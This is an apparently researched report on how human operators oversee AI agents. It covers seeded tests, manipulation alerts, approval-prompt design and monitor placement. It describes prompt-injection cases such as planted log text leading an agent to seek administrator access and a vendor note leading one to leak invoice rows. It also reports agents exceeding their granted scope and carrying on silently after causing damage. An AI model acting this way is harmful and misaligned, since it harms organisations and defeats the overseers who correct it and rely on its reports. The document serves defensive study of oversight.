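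The equivalent for agents is a seeded test, a harmless imitation of a dangerous request. In the login case, the testing software might insert a request to read the passwords on a server unrelated to the accountant. The request would appear in the usual prompt, and the software would block it even if the operator approved it. The operator would then learn that it was a test. The organisation should not run these tests during emergencies, when a false request could delay real work.

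Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a scale of how independently an agent works. Under their proposal, a bank could claim that a person approves every material action only if its logs show real review. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. As evidence, they suggest using how long reviewers take to approve actions, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

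Organisations should measure the unsafe and legitimate approval rates together. Suppose that in three months operators approve 38 of 96 seeded tests, an unsafe approval rate of about 40 per cent, and 1,900 of 2,000 legitimate requests, a legitimate approval rate of 95 per cent. Punishing operators only for unsafe approvals would encourage them to refuse nearly everything. Studies often leave out the legitimate approval rate. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment that sent imitation phishing emails to staff at a ministry, has no evidence on how often people reported genuine emails. For agents, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a better example because it measures decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests, along with decision time and confidence.

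Decision time is most useful for spotting approvals given without reading the prompt. Someone reading 240 words a minute needs 15 seconds for a 60-word prompt, so an operator who approves it in two seconds has not read it. A slow answer is weaker evidence that the operator read the prompt, since they may have been reading something else.

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the security conference DEF CON, proposes a more direct measure. Before approving, the operator types a prediction of what the agent is about to do. The organisation then compares the prediction with what the agent does, rather than with the agent's own description. This would catch an operator who approves a proper request without understanding it. Typing a prediction every time would be tiresome, though, so the method may suit occasional checks better than daily use.

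The number of tests depends on how precise the answer has to be. *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators* gives the standard formula, which for 95 per cent confidence is

$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the expected rate and $d$ the margin of error. An organisation that has no idea how its operators will do can set $p = 0.5$, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of ten percentage points, $d = 0.1$ and $n$ is about 96. Halving the margin to five points would take about 384 tests.

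Eight operators who each received one test a week would complete 96 tests in 12 weeks. That is enough for a rough figure for the team, but measuring each operator as precisely would take nearly two years. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, but a careless operator will probably fail repeatedly. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 96 tests would provide only as much information as about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 10 to about 14 points.

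Operators should know that tests take place but not when. People who expect tests look harder, and the tests make danger seem more common. With one test a week and one real attack a year, an operator would see 52 fake attacks for every real one. The measured rate therefore applies to a team that is being tested, and performance would probably slip if the tests stopped. Operators may also learn to recognise the tests, or refuse a real attack and assume it was only a test. To guard against these problems, the organisation can vary the tests and ask operators to report every suspicious request as well as refuse it.

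*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that testing readers with known cases did no better than having two people read every scan. A second approver might be the simpler choice for a rare and serious decision, such as granting administrator access. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue, and separating the person who approves an output from anyone who benefits from it.

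### A field study that could settle the dispute

Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether operators protecting their own systems would do much better than paid testers. A convincing study would have to take place at work, over months, and be run by people who don't sell any of the products involved. It could randomly assign operators from several organisations to three groups. In the first, a person would approve every consequential action. In the second, an automated reviewer would decide and refer only exceptions to a person. In the third, the automated reviewer would go first, and a person would then approve the consequential actions it allowed. Some operators in each group could also agree on a plan and limits before the agent starts, to test whether that helps.

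Every group would receive the same seeded tests, at a rate low enough that most prompts remained routine. The researchers would count the harmful requests that got through the whole arrangement, the legitimate requests it blocked, and the time it took. They would need about 385 tests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between unsafe approval rates of 50 and 40 per cent. If each operator received one test a month for six months, each group would need about 65 operators, or nearly 100 if results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1.

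The choice of tests would matter as much as their number. Some should be obviously dangerous, like the commands in Anthropic's experiment. Others should look ordinary and be wrong only because of something the operator knows that is missing from the software's data, such as a request to isolate the payroll laptop an hour before payday. If operators catch few of either kind, and almost none that the reviewer has missed, requiring them to approve every consequential action would be hard to justify. If they catch many of the second kind, organisations would have good reason to keep a person in charge of those decisions, even if software handles the rest.

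## Whether alerts about manipulation change what people do

A manipulation alert might help an operator who would otherwise overlook a harmful request among routine prompts. In the login case, it could point out the planted log entry before the operator answers. Researchers know a fair amount about whether people heed security warnings in web browsers. For AI agents, the main evidence is a single experiment that measured what people noticed, and noticing a problem is easier than stopping it.

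### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace in which an agent that an attacker has already manipulated misleads its user. They recruited 303 people through the online research platform Prolific. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39 per cent worked in IT or other technical jobs. The instructions described a work task, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, and did not mention security.

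There were nine scenarios, and each participant worked through three of them in a session of about 40 minutes. The agents wrote cover letters, ranked job candidates, scored a medical questionnaire, assessed code, searched the web, recommended a software package, booked appointments and travel, answered email, and compared fares. An attack was present in every scenario. Each participant saw one of three warnings:

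- **Static disclaimer:** a single notice at the start, like a cookie banner.
- **Persistent reminder:** a small icon and warning beside each of the agent's responses.
- **Interrupting alert:** a dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, halted the work, and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

Participants then answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output and, if so, what. They noticed something in 8.6 per cent of tasks with the disclaimer, 20.0 per cent with the reminder and 25.0 per cent with the alert. The share who correctly described the attack rose from 2.7 per cent with the disclaimer to 17.2 per cent with the alert. (One passage of the paper labels these last two figures as noticing rates, but elsewhere 2.7 per cent is the share who identified the attack.) Every participant was given some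 warning, but the disclaimer came close to none, since only 24 per cent of the people who got it confirmed having seen it.

"Noticing" is a generous measure because it includes everyone who answered "unsure", and a dialog that interrupts people over suspicious output will lead some of them to say they were unsure. Every scenario contained an attack, so the study also can't show how often people would have reported a problem with a good answer. The increase in correct descriptions is the best evidence that the alert had an effect, because it is harder to explain in other ways. Even so, about five in six participants who got the strongest warning could not say what was wrong.

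A participant could also accept a manipulated ranking, submit it, and still count as having noticed by mentioning a doubt in the questionnaire. This is like an operator in the login case who grants administrator access and remarks at the end of the shift that the log looked odd.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many people saw each warning. Its method description gives three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its results tables give 183, 60 and 60. The second set is probably right, because it matches the paper's overall noticing rate of 14.1 per cent, while balanced groups would have produced about 18 per cent. But the paper does not explain how random assignment led to such uneven groups. If people ended up in them some other way, differences between the people could account for part of the result.

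The smaller groups also make it hard to rank the two stronger warnings. With 60 people in each group doing three tasks each, participants noticed something in about 36 of 180 tasks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both warnings worked much better than the disclaimer.

### Easy and hard checks

The alert helped a lot in some scenarios and hardly at all in others.

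| Scenario | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Fare comparison | 7.9% | 15% |

If the groups were the smaller ones, about 20 people did each scenario with the alert. Fifteen per cent would then be three people, so the gains for email and fares may not be real.

Li, Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to how much work checking takes. Anyone who reread the manipulated cover letter could see its odd spelling. The search agent had invented its citations, which a reader could look up. The fare agent had raised a competitor's price, and participants could catch this only by questioning a number that looked ordinary. The researchers think that kind of check overloads people, who then start guessing.

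The email scenario suggests another reason. The agent had sent out private details and then deleted the messages, so participants who checked had little to find. More effort would not have helped them much, but an alert that included a copy of the deleted message would have made checking easy.

Li, Dai and colleagues also report that people knew which tasks were risky without acting any more safely. Participants rated the attack on the medical questionnaire as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3 per cent of the time. But the ratings may not reflect what people were thinking while they worked, because the sample questionnaire describes the manipulation before asking for the severity rating.

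### Technical experts and rising trust

Participants with advanced technical expertise noticed manipulation less often than the others under all three warnings. Their rates were 6.8 per cent with the disclaimer (9.6 per cent for the others), 18.4 per cent with the reminder (21.5) and 22.2 per cent with the alert (26.5). Among participants who had only the disclaimer, none of the experts noticed anything when the agent recommended a malicious software package, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others.

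The researchers suggest this is because experts concentrate on the quality of what the agent produces and assume that it worked from sound material. For example, an expert can confirm that the recommended code would run but not ask where the package came from. This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no significance test for the comparison, and even the largest of the three gaps, in the disclaimer group, is small enough to be chance. The alert also seems to have helped experts about as much as everyone else.

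More worryingly, participants who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI agents more than before. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Among people who got the interrupting alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed it. Li, Dai and colleagues take the high ratings to mean that people welcome a useful interruption. But the alert had failed for the group that gave the higher rating, so a company that judged its alerts by user satisfaction could end up keeping ineffective ones.

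### What people do when a browser warns them

Each of the three HAT-Lab designs has a precedent on the web: the cookie notice for the disclaimer, the lock icon in the address bar for the reminder, and the full-page warning that blocks a dangerous site for the alert. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes earlier laboratory work in which interrupting warnings worked better than passive ones. In one experiment with 60 people, simulated phishing attacks succeeded 90 per cent of the time against people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45 per cent of the time against those who saw its interrupting warning, and never against those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

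Akhawe and Felt then measured behaviour outside the laboratory. They used anonymous usage data from Chrome and Firefox to record what people did after more than 25 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
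| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings can change what people do, and a good one stops more than nine in ten people. The most likely reason the rows differ is that some warnings are right more often than others. Both browsers use the same list of malicious and phishing sites, which is almost never wrong. An identity warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set something up badly.

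The gap between the browsers on identity warnings has several possible causes. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, which may have taught people to dismiss it. Chrome also did not let users past the warning on some important sites, so its figure excludes those sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

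In Chrome, users dismissed the most common identity warning fastest. Certificates from untrusted issuers caused 56 per cent of these warnings, and users continued past 81.8 per cent of them, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6 per cent of the warnings. Users continued past 57.4 per cent of those and took longer to do so.

Other details are relevant to the design of alerts for agents. Users rarely opened the explanations. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6 per cent of identity warnings, and no one in the Firefox data clicked "Technical Details". Responses varied with the specific problem in Chrome, which named it in the main text, but were much the same for all problems in Firefox, which left it to a later dialog. Extra clicks did little to deter people, since 84 per cent of those who made Firefox's first two clicks also made the third.

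Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt treat as more technical on average, offer a parallel with HAT-Lab's experts. They continued past 34.8 per cent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 per cent for Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and it reversed for Chrome's malware warning.

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more it looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking, apparently because they had clicked through so many of those. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. By the same logic, operators will probably answer a manipulation alert out of habit if it looks like the approval prompt they answer 50 times a day.

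### Nine true alerts and a hundred false ones

Malware warnings could work because they were nearly always right. It will be much harder to make alerts about manipulated agents as reliable, because manipulation is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which result from manipulation, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. The operator gets 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 is real.

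In general, the share of alerts that are true is

$$P = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of actions that result from manipulation, $D$ the share of those the detector catches, and $F$ the share of ordinary actions that set it off. With $\pi$ this small, improving $D$ barely matters for $P$. A detector that caught all ten would still produce 100 false alerts. Reducing $F$ to 0.1 per cent would leave about ten, and nearly half of the alerts would then be true.

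Operators would stop fewer than three of the nine manipulated actions if they ignored true alerts as often as Chrome users ignored identity warnings, and eight if they ignored them as often as Firefox users ignored malware warnings. Frequent false alarms make operators more likely to ignore true alerts.

A 1 per cent false-alarm rate may also be optimistic. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 detectors on web pages, about half of which contained planted instructions. With both kinds of page weighted equally, the detectors' average accuracy was about 90 per cent on pages with no harmless elements that resembled an attack, and about 81 per cent on pages with three. The 90 per cent figure comes from only 44 pages, and the averages include some weak detectors. The paper's own detector did considerably better than most.

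A detector with 81 per cent accuracy that made both kinds of mistake at the same rate would produce 8 true alerts and about 1,900 false ones across the 10,000 actions. Security logs may be as difficult as cluttered web pages, since they are full of commands and error messages that contain instructions.

Detectors may also catch fewer than the assumed 90 per cent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss fully developed attacks. Recognising such an attack is like recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

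In the login case, an alert is more likely to be correct because the operator already suspects an intruder. If manipulation caused 100 of the 10,000 actions instead of 10, the original detector would give 90 true alerts and 99 false ones. The same alert therefore deserves more attention during an investigation than during routine operation.

### What the alert should contain

HAT-Lab varied how a warning was presented but not the facts in it, so the best content can only be inferred. The email scenario and the browser data both suggest that an alert should contain enough evidence for the operator to check the claim on the spot. An alert for the suspicious login might look like this:

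| The operator needs to know | In the login case |
|---|---|
| What the software found | Text worded as an instruction to whatever reads the log, with the passage itself |
| Where it came from | An entry in the laptop's activity log, in a field that outsiders can fill in |
| What the agent did afterwards | It read 14 more entries and then asked for administrator access; it has changed nothing |
| What the agent can reach now | Login records, one week of this laptop's log, and the SOC's case file |
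| What is uncertain | Whether the text influenced the request |
| What the operator can do | Inspect the entry, restart the agent from before it, end the session, or mark a false alarm and resume |

The alert itself should show the suspect passage, because few people open a link for details. The passage should be short, clearly marked as untrusted, and displayed as plain text with no working links, because text written to mislead an agent could also mislead a tired operator.

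The alert lists the agent's later actions because an operator who learns only that the log contained a planted instruction can't tell whether it had any effect. A list of 14 harmless reads and one unexpected request is quick to check, and it shows the point after which the agent's conclusions are in doubt. The alert also includes the agent's current access so that the operator can judge how urgent the matter is. The operator has time to think if the agent can only read one laptop's log, but not if it already controls every account.

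Stating the uncertainty is partly a defence against the false reassurance that Li, Dai and colleagues found. The alert could add how often similar alerts have turned out to be real, though an operator who reads "one in 12" may decide not to check. This figure would probably work better next to evidence that the operator can check in ten seconds than on its own.

The choices an alert offers matter because if its only button is "OK", the operator can do nothing but dismiss it. Refusing the request for administrator access is not enough, because the manipulated agent would keep working. Restarting the agent from before the planted entry removes that text from its context and keeps the earlier findings.

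No button should stand out as the default. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, found that people who saw a default button in a cookie dialog agreed to more uses of their data, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. A highlighted "Resume" button could have the same effect on a tired operator.

### Who should raise the alert

The agent is badly placed to report its own manipulation. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final response to the user showed no sign of it. An agent may well notice planted text and usefully mention it, but the operator can't take the absence of a warning as evidence that the agent wasn't manipulated.

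The alert should therefore come from a component that the agent cannot switch off, reword or answer. Zhang and colleagues place their detector between the agent and its tools, where it checks what a tool returns before the agent reads it. Ordinary software can then compile the alert from the detector's finding and the log of tool calls, without asking the agent for a summary. The alert should also appear in a part of the screen where the agent cannot write. If warnings appeared in the same window as the agent's messages, planted text could lead the agent to display a false all-clear.

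A detector is vulnerable because it has to read the attacker's text to judge it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome browser splits the work between two components. A classifier reads each page and looks for planted instructions. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, sees only a description of the agent's proposed action, not the page, and decides whether that action serves the user's goal.

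Google (2026) recommends that developers use similar critics to compare a tool call's name and inputs with the user's request before the tool runs. In the login case, a critic could flag a request for administrator access during a read-only investigation without reading the log. However, its check would not show whether the agent had been following planted text or had overreached on its own, so the operator also needs the detector's finding. An alert is much more likely to be true when both the critic and the detector flag a problem than when only one does.

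### When to interrupt, notify or only log

In the example, alerting the operator every time would interrupt them roughly 109 times, nearly always unnecessarily. It is better to base the decision to interrupt on both the alert and what the agent is trying to do.

The software should interrupt the operator when the agent has read suspicious text and then attempts a consequential action, such as changing access rights or sending data out. It should hold the action until the operator decides. If one action in 20 is consequential and the false alarms are spread evenly across actions, only about 5 of the 100 false alerts would interrupt anyone. If all nine manipulated actions that the detector catches are consequential, 9 of about 14 interruptions would involve actual manipulation.

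When the software finds planted text while the agent is only reading and analysing, the interface should notify the human overseer without stopping the work. It should show the notice again beside the agent's final report. Text that persuades the agent to call the login harmless never triggers a consequential action, so a rule that only interrupts such actions would miss it.

The interface should log weak signals that aren't followed by a risky action, so that someone can review them together later. Several from the same source could justify a notice. Repeated alerts about one piece of text should count as one. Otherwise, an agent that rereads a planted entry 40 times will overwhelm the operator with alerts.

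If suspicious text causes an agent's actions to be held, an intruder who learned this could plant such text to slow the defenders down. It is safer to hold only the risky action and let the agent keep reading. For urgent containment, such as isolating a laptop, the operator would need to be able to act without waiting for the agent.

### Warnings in current products

Several products already detect planted instructions, but they differ in whether they warn the model, the person or both.

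| Product | What the model receives | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A warning beside the suspicious content | Approval prompts, or notices of blocked actions in auto mode |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Reminders to ignore planted instructions | A notice that Gemini blocked or excluded content |
| Gemini in Chrome | Feedback when the critic rejects an action | A work log, confirmations, and control of the task after repeated failures |
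| ChatGPT | An instruction to try another way, if the software blocks a transfer | In other cases, the data about to leave, with a request to confirm |

Warning the model takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes surrounding the content Gemini reads with reminders to stick to the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. The filter in Claude Code also warns the model. These warnings may well prevent attacks, but they rely on the same model the attacker is trying to mislead.

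In Google's office products, Gemini may also warn the user when it finds a threat in a document it is summarising, by displaying a yellow banner with a "Learn more" link (Google, 2025). Google tells administrators that the notice reads "A security risk was identified and blocked" if all the material is suspicious or the conversation contains an injection attempt, and "Some content was excluded for security reasons" if only part of the material is.

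That is reasonable for a summary, because Gemini has already left the material out and the user has little to decide. But neither sentence names the email or document, so if the detector was wrong, the user may not know which message is missing. An operator would need much more information, and the browser research suggests that few would follow the link to get it.

Chrome directs most of its response to the model. When the critic rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and tries a different plan, and it can hand the task back to the user if it keeps failing. The classifier blocks actions based on content it judges to be an attack. The user can follow a log of the agent's steps and must confirm before the agent signs in with a saved password or visits certain sensitive sites. The agent also tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. Parker does not describe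 a notice telling the user that a page tried to manipulate the agent, so someone who gets a task back may not learn why.

ChatGPT's Safe Url feature checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, rather than trying to recognise planted text. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its Atlas browser. Showing the information gives the user something concrete to check, which seemed to help in HAT-Lab. However, the feature covers only data leaving the conversation, so it would not respond to a request for administrator access.

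Correcting the agent without telling the user makes sense for shopping or summarising email, where the user doesn't need to act on a failed attack. In a SOC, the operator should hear about an attempt even if the agent ignored it, because the attempt is itself evidence. An instruction planted in the accountant's log, for example, is a strong sign that the login was hostile.

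## What information an approval prompt should show

Most requests reach the operator without a manipulation alert, so the approval prompt has to contain enough information to judge them. Many prompts show only the command the agent wants to run. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 31 of these reports, they identified as one cause an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

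### Commands and their effects

In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both the old and the new word. The user had to work out from the script that it would change only one word. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that editing command, which can rewrite any file the agent can reach. Short commands can be just as hard to interpret, since a command that appears to install a program may run any code the installer's author included.

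Thirty-one reports out of 290 is a modest share. User review played a part in 105 reports, but in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, so no one would have read a better prompt. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to turn on automatic approval, which is plausible, but the reports cannot prove it. The reports are also a poor guide to how often prompts fail, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a near miss.

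The reports are more useful for deciding what a prompt should mention. Zhong and colleagues looked more closely at the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42 per cent of them, the harm extended beyond the project folder. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved a permanent loss. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users could not count on it to report the damage.

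YoloFS, a filesystem, removes the need to predict what an agent's commands will do. It lets the commands run but holds every change in a staging area, then lists the files the agent created, altered, deleted or moved. Nothing becomes permanent until the user accepts it. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

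Staging works for file changes because software can hold them back. It can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Neither YoloFS nor Caper, which tries commands out on a snapshot, can test a grant of administrator access in another system, so the prompt in the login case has to describe the effects beforehand.

### Authorised access, actual access and the pending action

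A line such as "Permissions: log reader" can obscure the differences between what the operator authorised, what the agent can technically reach, and what the pending action would do. In the login case, the operator authorised the agent to read one laptop's log. The agent's credential might give it access to every laptop's log, and the pending request would let the agent alter every employee's account.

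The operator should respond differently to excessive access than to an unauthorised action. If the agent can access more than the operator authorised, someone should narrow the credential, even if the agent has behaved perfectly. If the pending action goes beyond what the operator authorised, the operator has to find out why the agent requested it before answering the prompt.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects. Every change was within its permissions, so a display that listed only those permissions would have shown nothing wrong.

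Besides the operator's original instruction, a scope display needs seven kinds of information:

- The targets, named exactly and counted. "Staff accounts" could mean three accounts or three thousand.
- The credentials the agent would use, and what else they open.
- The data it would read, change or send, and who would receive it.
- The duration of the access, including whether it ends without anyone having to remember.
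- Whether someone can reverse the action, and how.
- The earlier steps that bear on the request, such as what the agent read just before making it.
- Any gaps in the record, such as a tool whose activity the software cannot see.

Official guidance supports much of this list. The joint advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends limiting an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and period it needs. It also warns that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring, which is a good reason to show gaps. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats access to sensitive data and external systems, the power to make changes, and reversibility as factors that affect how much harm an agent can do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its IT requests by severity, reversibility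 and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos does not let its agent change permissions, so the request in the login case would never reach a prompt there.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state both whether a user can roll an action back and what recovery mechanism is available. Deleting a file is much less serious if it was backed up ten minutes ago than if it is the only copy, but the command may look the same in both cases.

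All this information is hard to fit on a screen that people will read. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* summarises the official advice as keeping approval requests "contextual and digestible", but more context usually makes a prompt harder to digest. Two recent sets of experiments tested how to organise the information.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Even an exact description of the pending action can leave out the reason to refuse it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is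 an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An operator can see the problem only by connecting the attachment to the raw rows and to the user's totals-only restriction.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure, because the forbidden result comes from several steps together. Their Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen meant to make such failures visible. It follows four principles:

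1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer does not have to remember it.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of what the agent did, and check them again if they change after approval.
3. State the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant earlier steps in one place.
4. Link each part of that statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

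In the invoice example, the screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the proposed step would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare this information with the restriction shown above it.

Behind the screen, software keeps track of which files came from which others. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it. Before a consequential action, the software works out the combined effect and reaches one of three verdicts:

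$$V = \begin{cases} \text{unknown} & \text{if the record is incomplete} \\ \text{violation} & \text{if the combined effect breaks the user's policy} \\ \text{allowed} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The software checks for missing evidence first, so it cannot return "allowed" merely because it found no problem. In the login case, an agent might attach a summary of its findings that it made with a tool that keeps no record of its inputs. The software should then return "unknown" and tell the operator which record is missing.

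### Eighty reviewers and four screens

To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 proposals from an agent working with email, documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the proposals were malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time |
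|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, which is unlikely to be chance alone even with 20 people per interface. The study cannot separate the effects of the restriction and the log in the second half of that fall, because the two appeared together.

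The evidence for organising the facts is much weaker. After adjusting for the task and other factors, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log. The 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so it includes no effect. The study had 120 unsafe proposals per interface, but it would have needed roughly 450 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large, even if every decision were independent. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, and participants answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7 compared with 76.7 per cent), though the comprehension difference is also uncertain.

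Reviewers seem to have approved fewer unsafe requests partly because more detail made them suspicious. In signal-detection terms, the criterion fell from about 0.75 with the short description to 0.19 with the ledger, which indicates a greater readiness to refuse. Reviewers also showed better judgement with the ledger, as sensitivity rose from about 1.26 to 1.77.

Where attacks are rare, that readiness to block would mostly stop proper requests. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests of which 10 were dangerous, the short description would let through five or six dangerous requests and block about 83 proper ones. The ledger would let through two or three dangerous requests and block about 140 proper ones. The ledger may therefore be the better choice for requests to administer every account in a company and the worse one for requests to read a file. The rates would probably differ in ordinary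 work, because malicious requests are far rarer there than in this study.

The ledger also did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where it should have helped most. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe proposals with both the ledger and the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a result that passed through several files, and propose a small diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

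The request in the login case is simpler because "change nothing" and "administrator access" plainly conflict. Reviewers approved 7 of 40 of these obvious violations with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log. So people approved about one in five obvious violations even with the restriction in front of them.

### Using the same record to block actions

The reviewers saw accurate statements, but in practice the software has to identify an action's consequences itself. In a separate test without human reviewers, it caught 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the software caught only 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alarms rose to 15. A general warning that an action is sensitive therefore doesn't adequately replace checking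 the action against what the operator asked for.

The researchers also used the software to block actions. Without it, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the software blocked both violations and unknowns, that number fell to 6, and the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. If software can identify a violation this reliably, there is little reason to ask a tired operator about it. People are more useful when the verdict is "unknown", if the prompt shows what information is missing.

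In a security operations centre (SOC), many verdicts may be "unknown" because an intruder can disable logging and different systems keep different records. When only part of the record was available, the software caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking whenever the verdict was "unknown" cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7 per cent.

### Faster checking and false confidence

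A clear summary can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines the trace, the record of steps an interface shows to the person checking an agent's work. Its three studies used Microsoft's web-browsing agent Magentic-UI and had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study tested the usual long list of steps and screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed the estimate.

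The researchers then tried three shorter designs. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes. The citation design was a short written account with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of conditions a correct answer had to meet, followed by the agent's assumptions.

| Design | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
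|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each design had its own three tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants' written comments also help explain it, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps encourages that judgment, since it shows that the agent looked up a price but not that the agent found the wrong one. Participants also valued the specification for showing what the agent had failed to find, which supports listing such gaps in an approval prompt.

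For the last study, the researchers built a new interface that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the old one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the old, but the interval around this difference includes zero.

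Accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct using the new interface and 35 using the old one. The paper's figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. For the 11 wrong answers people accepted with each interface, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new one and 3.64 with the old one. That difference is also uncertain in so small a study, but it is worrying because an operator who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it again.

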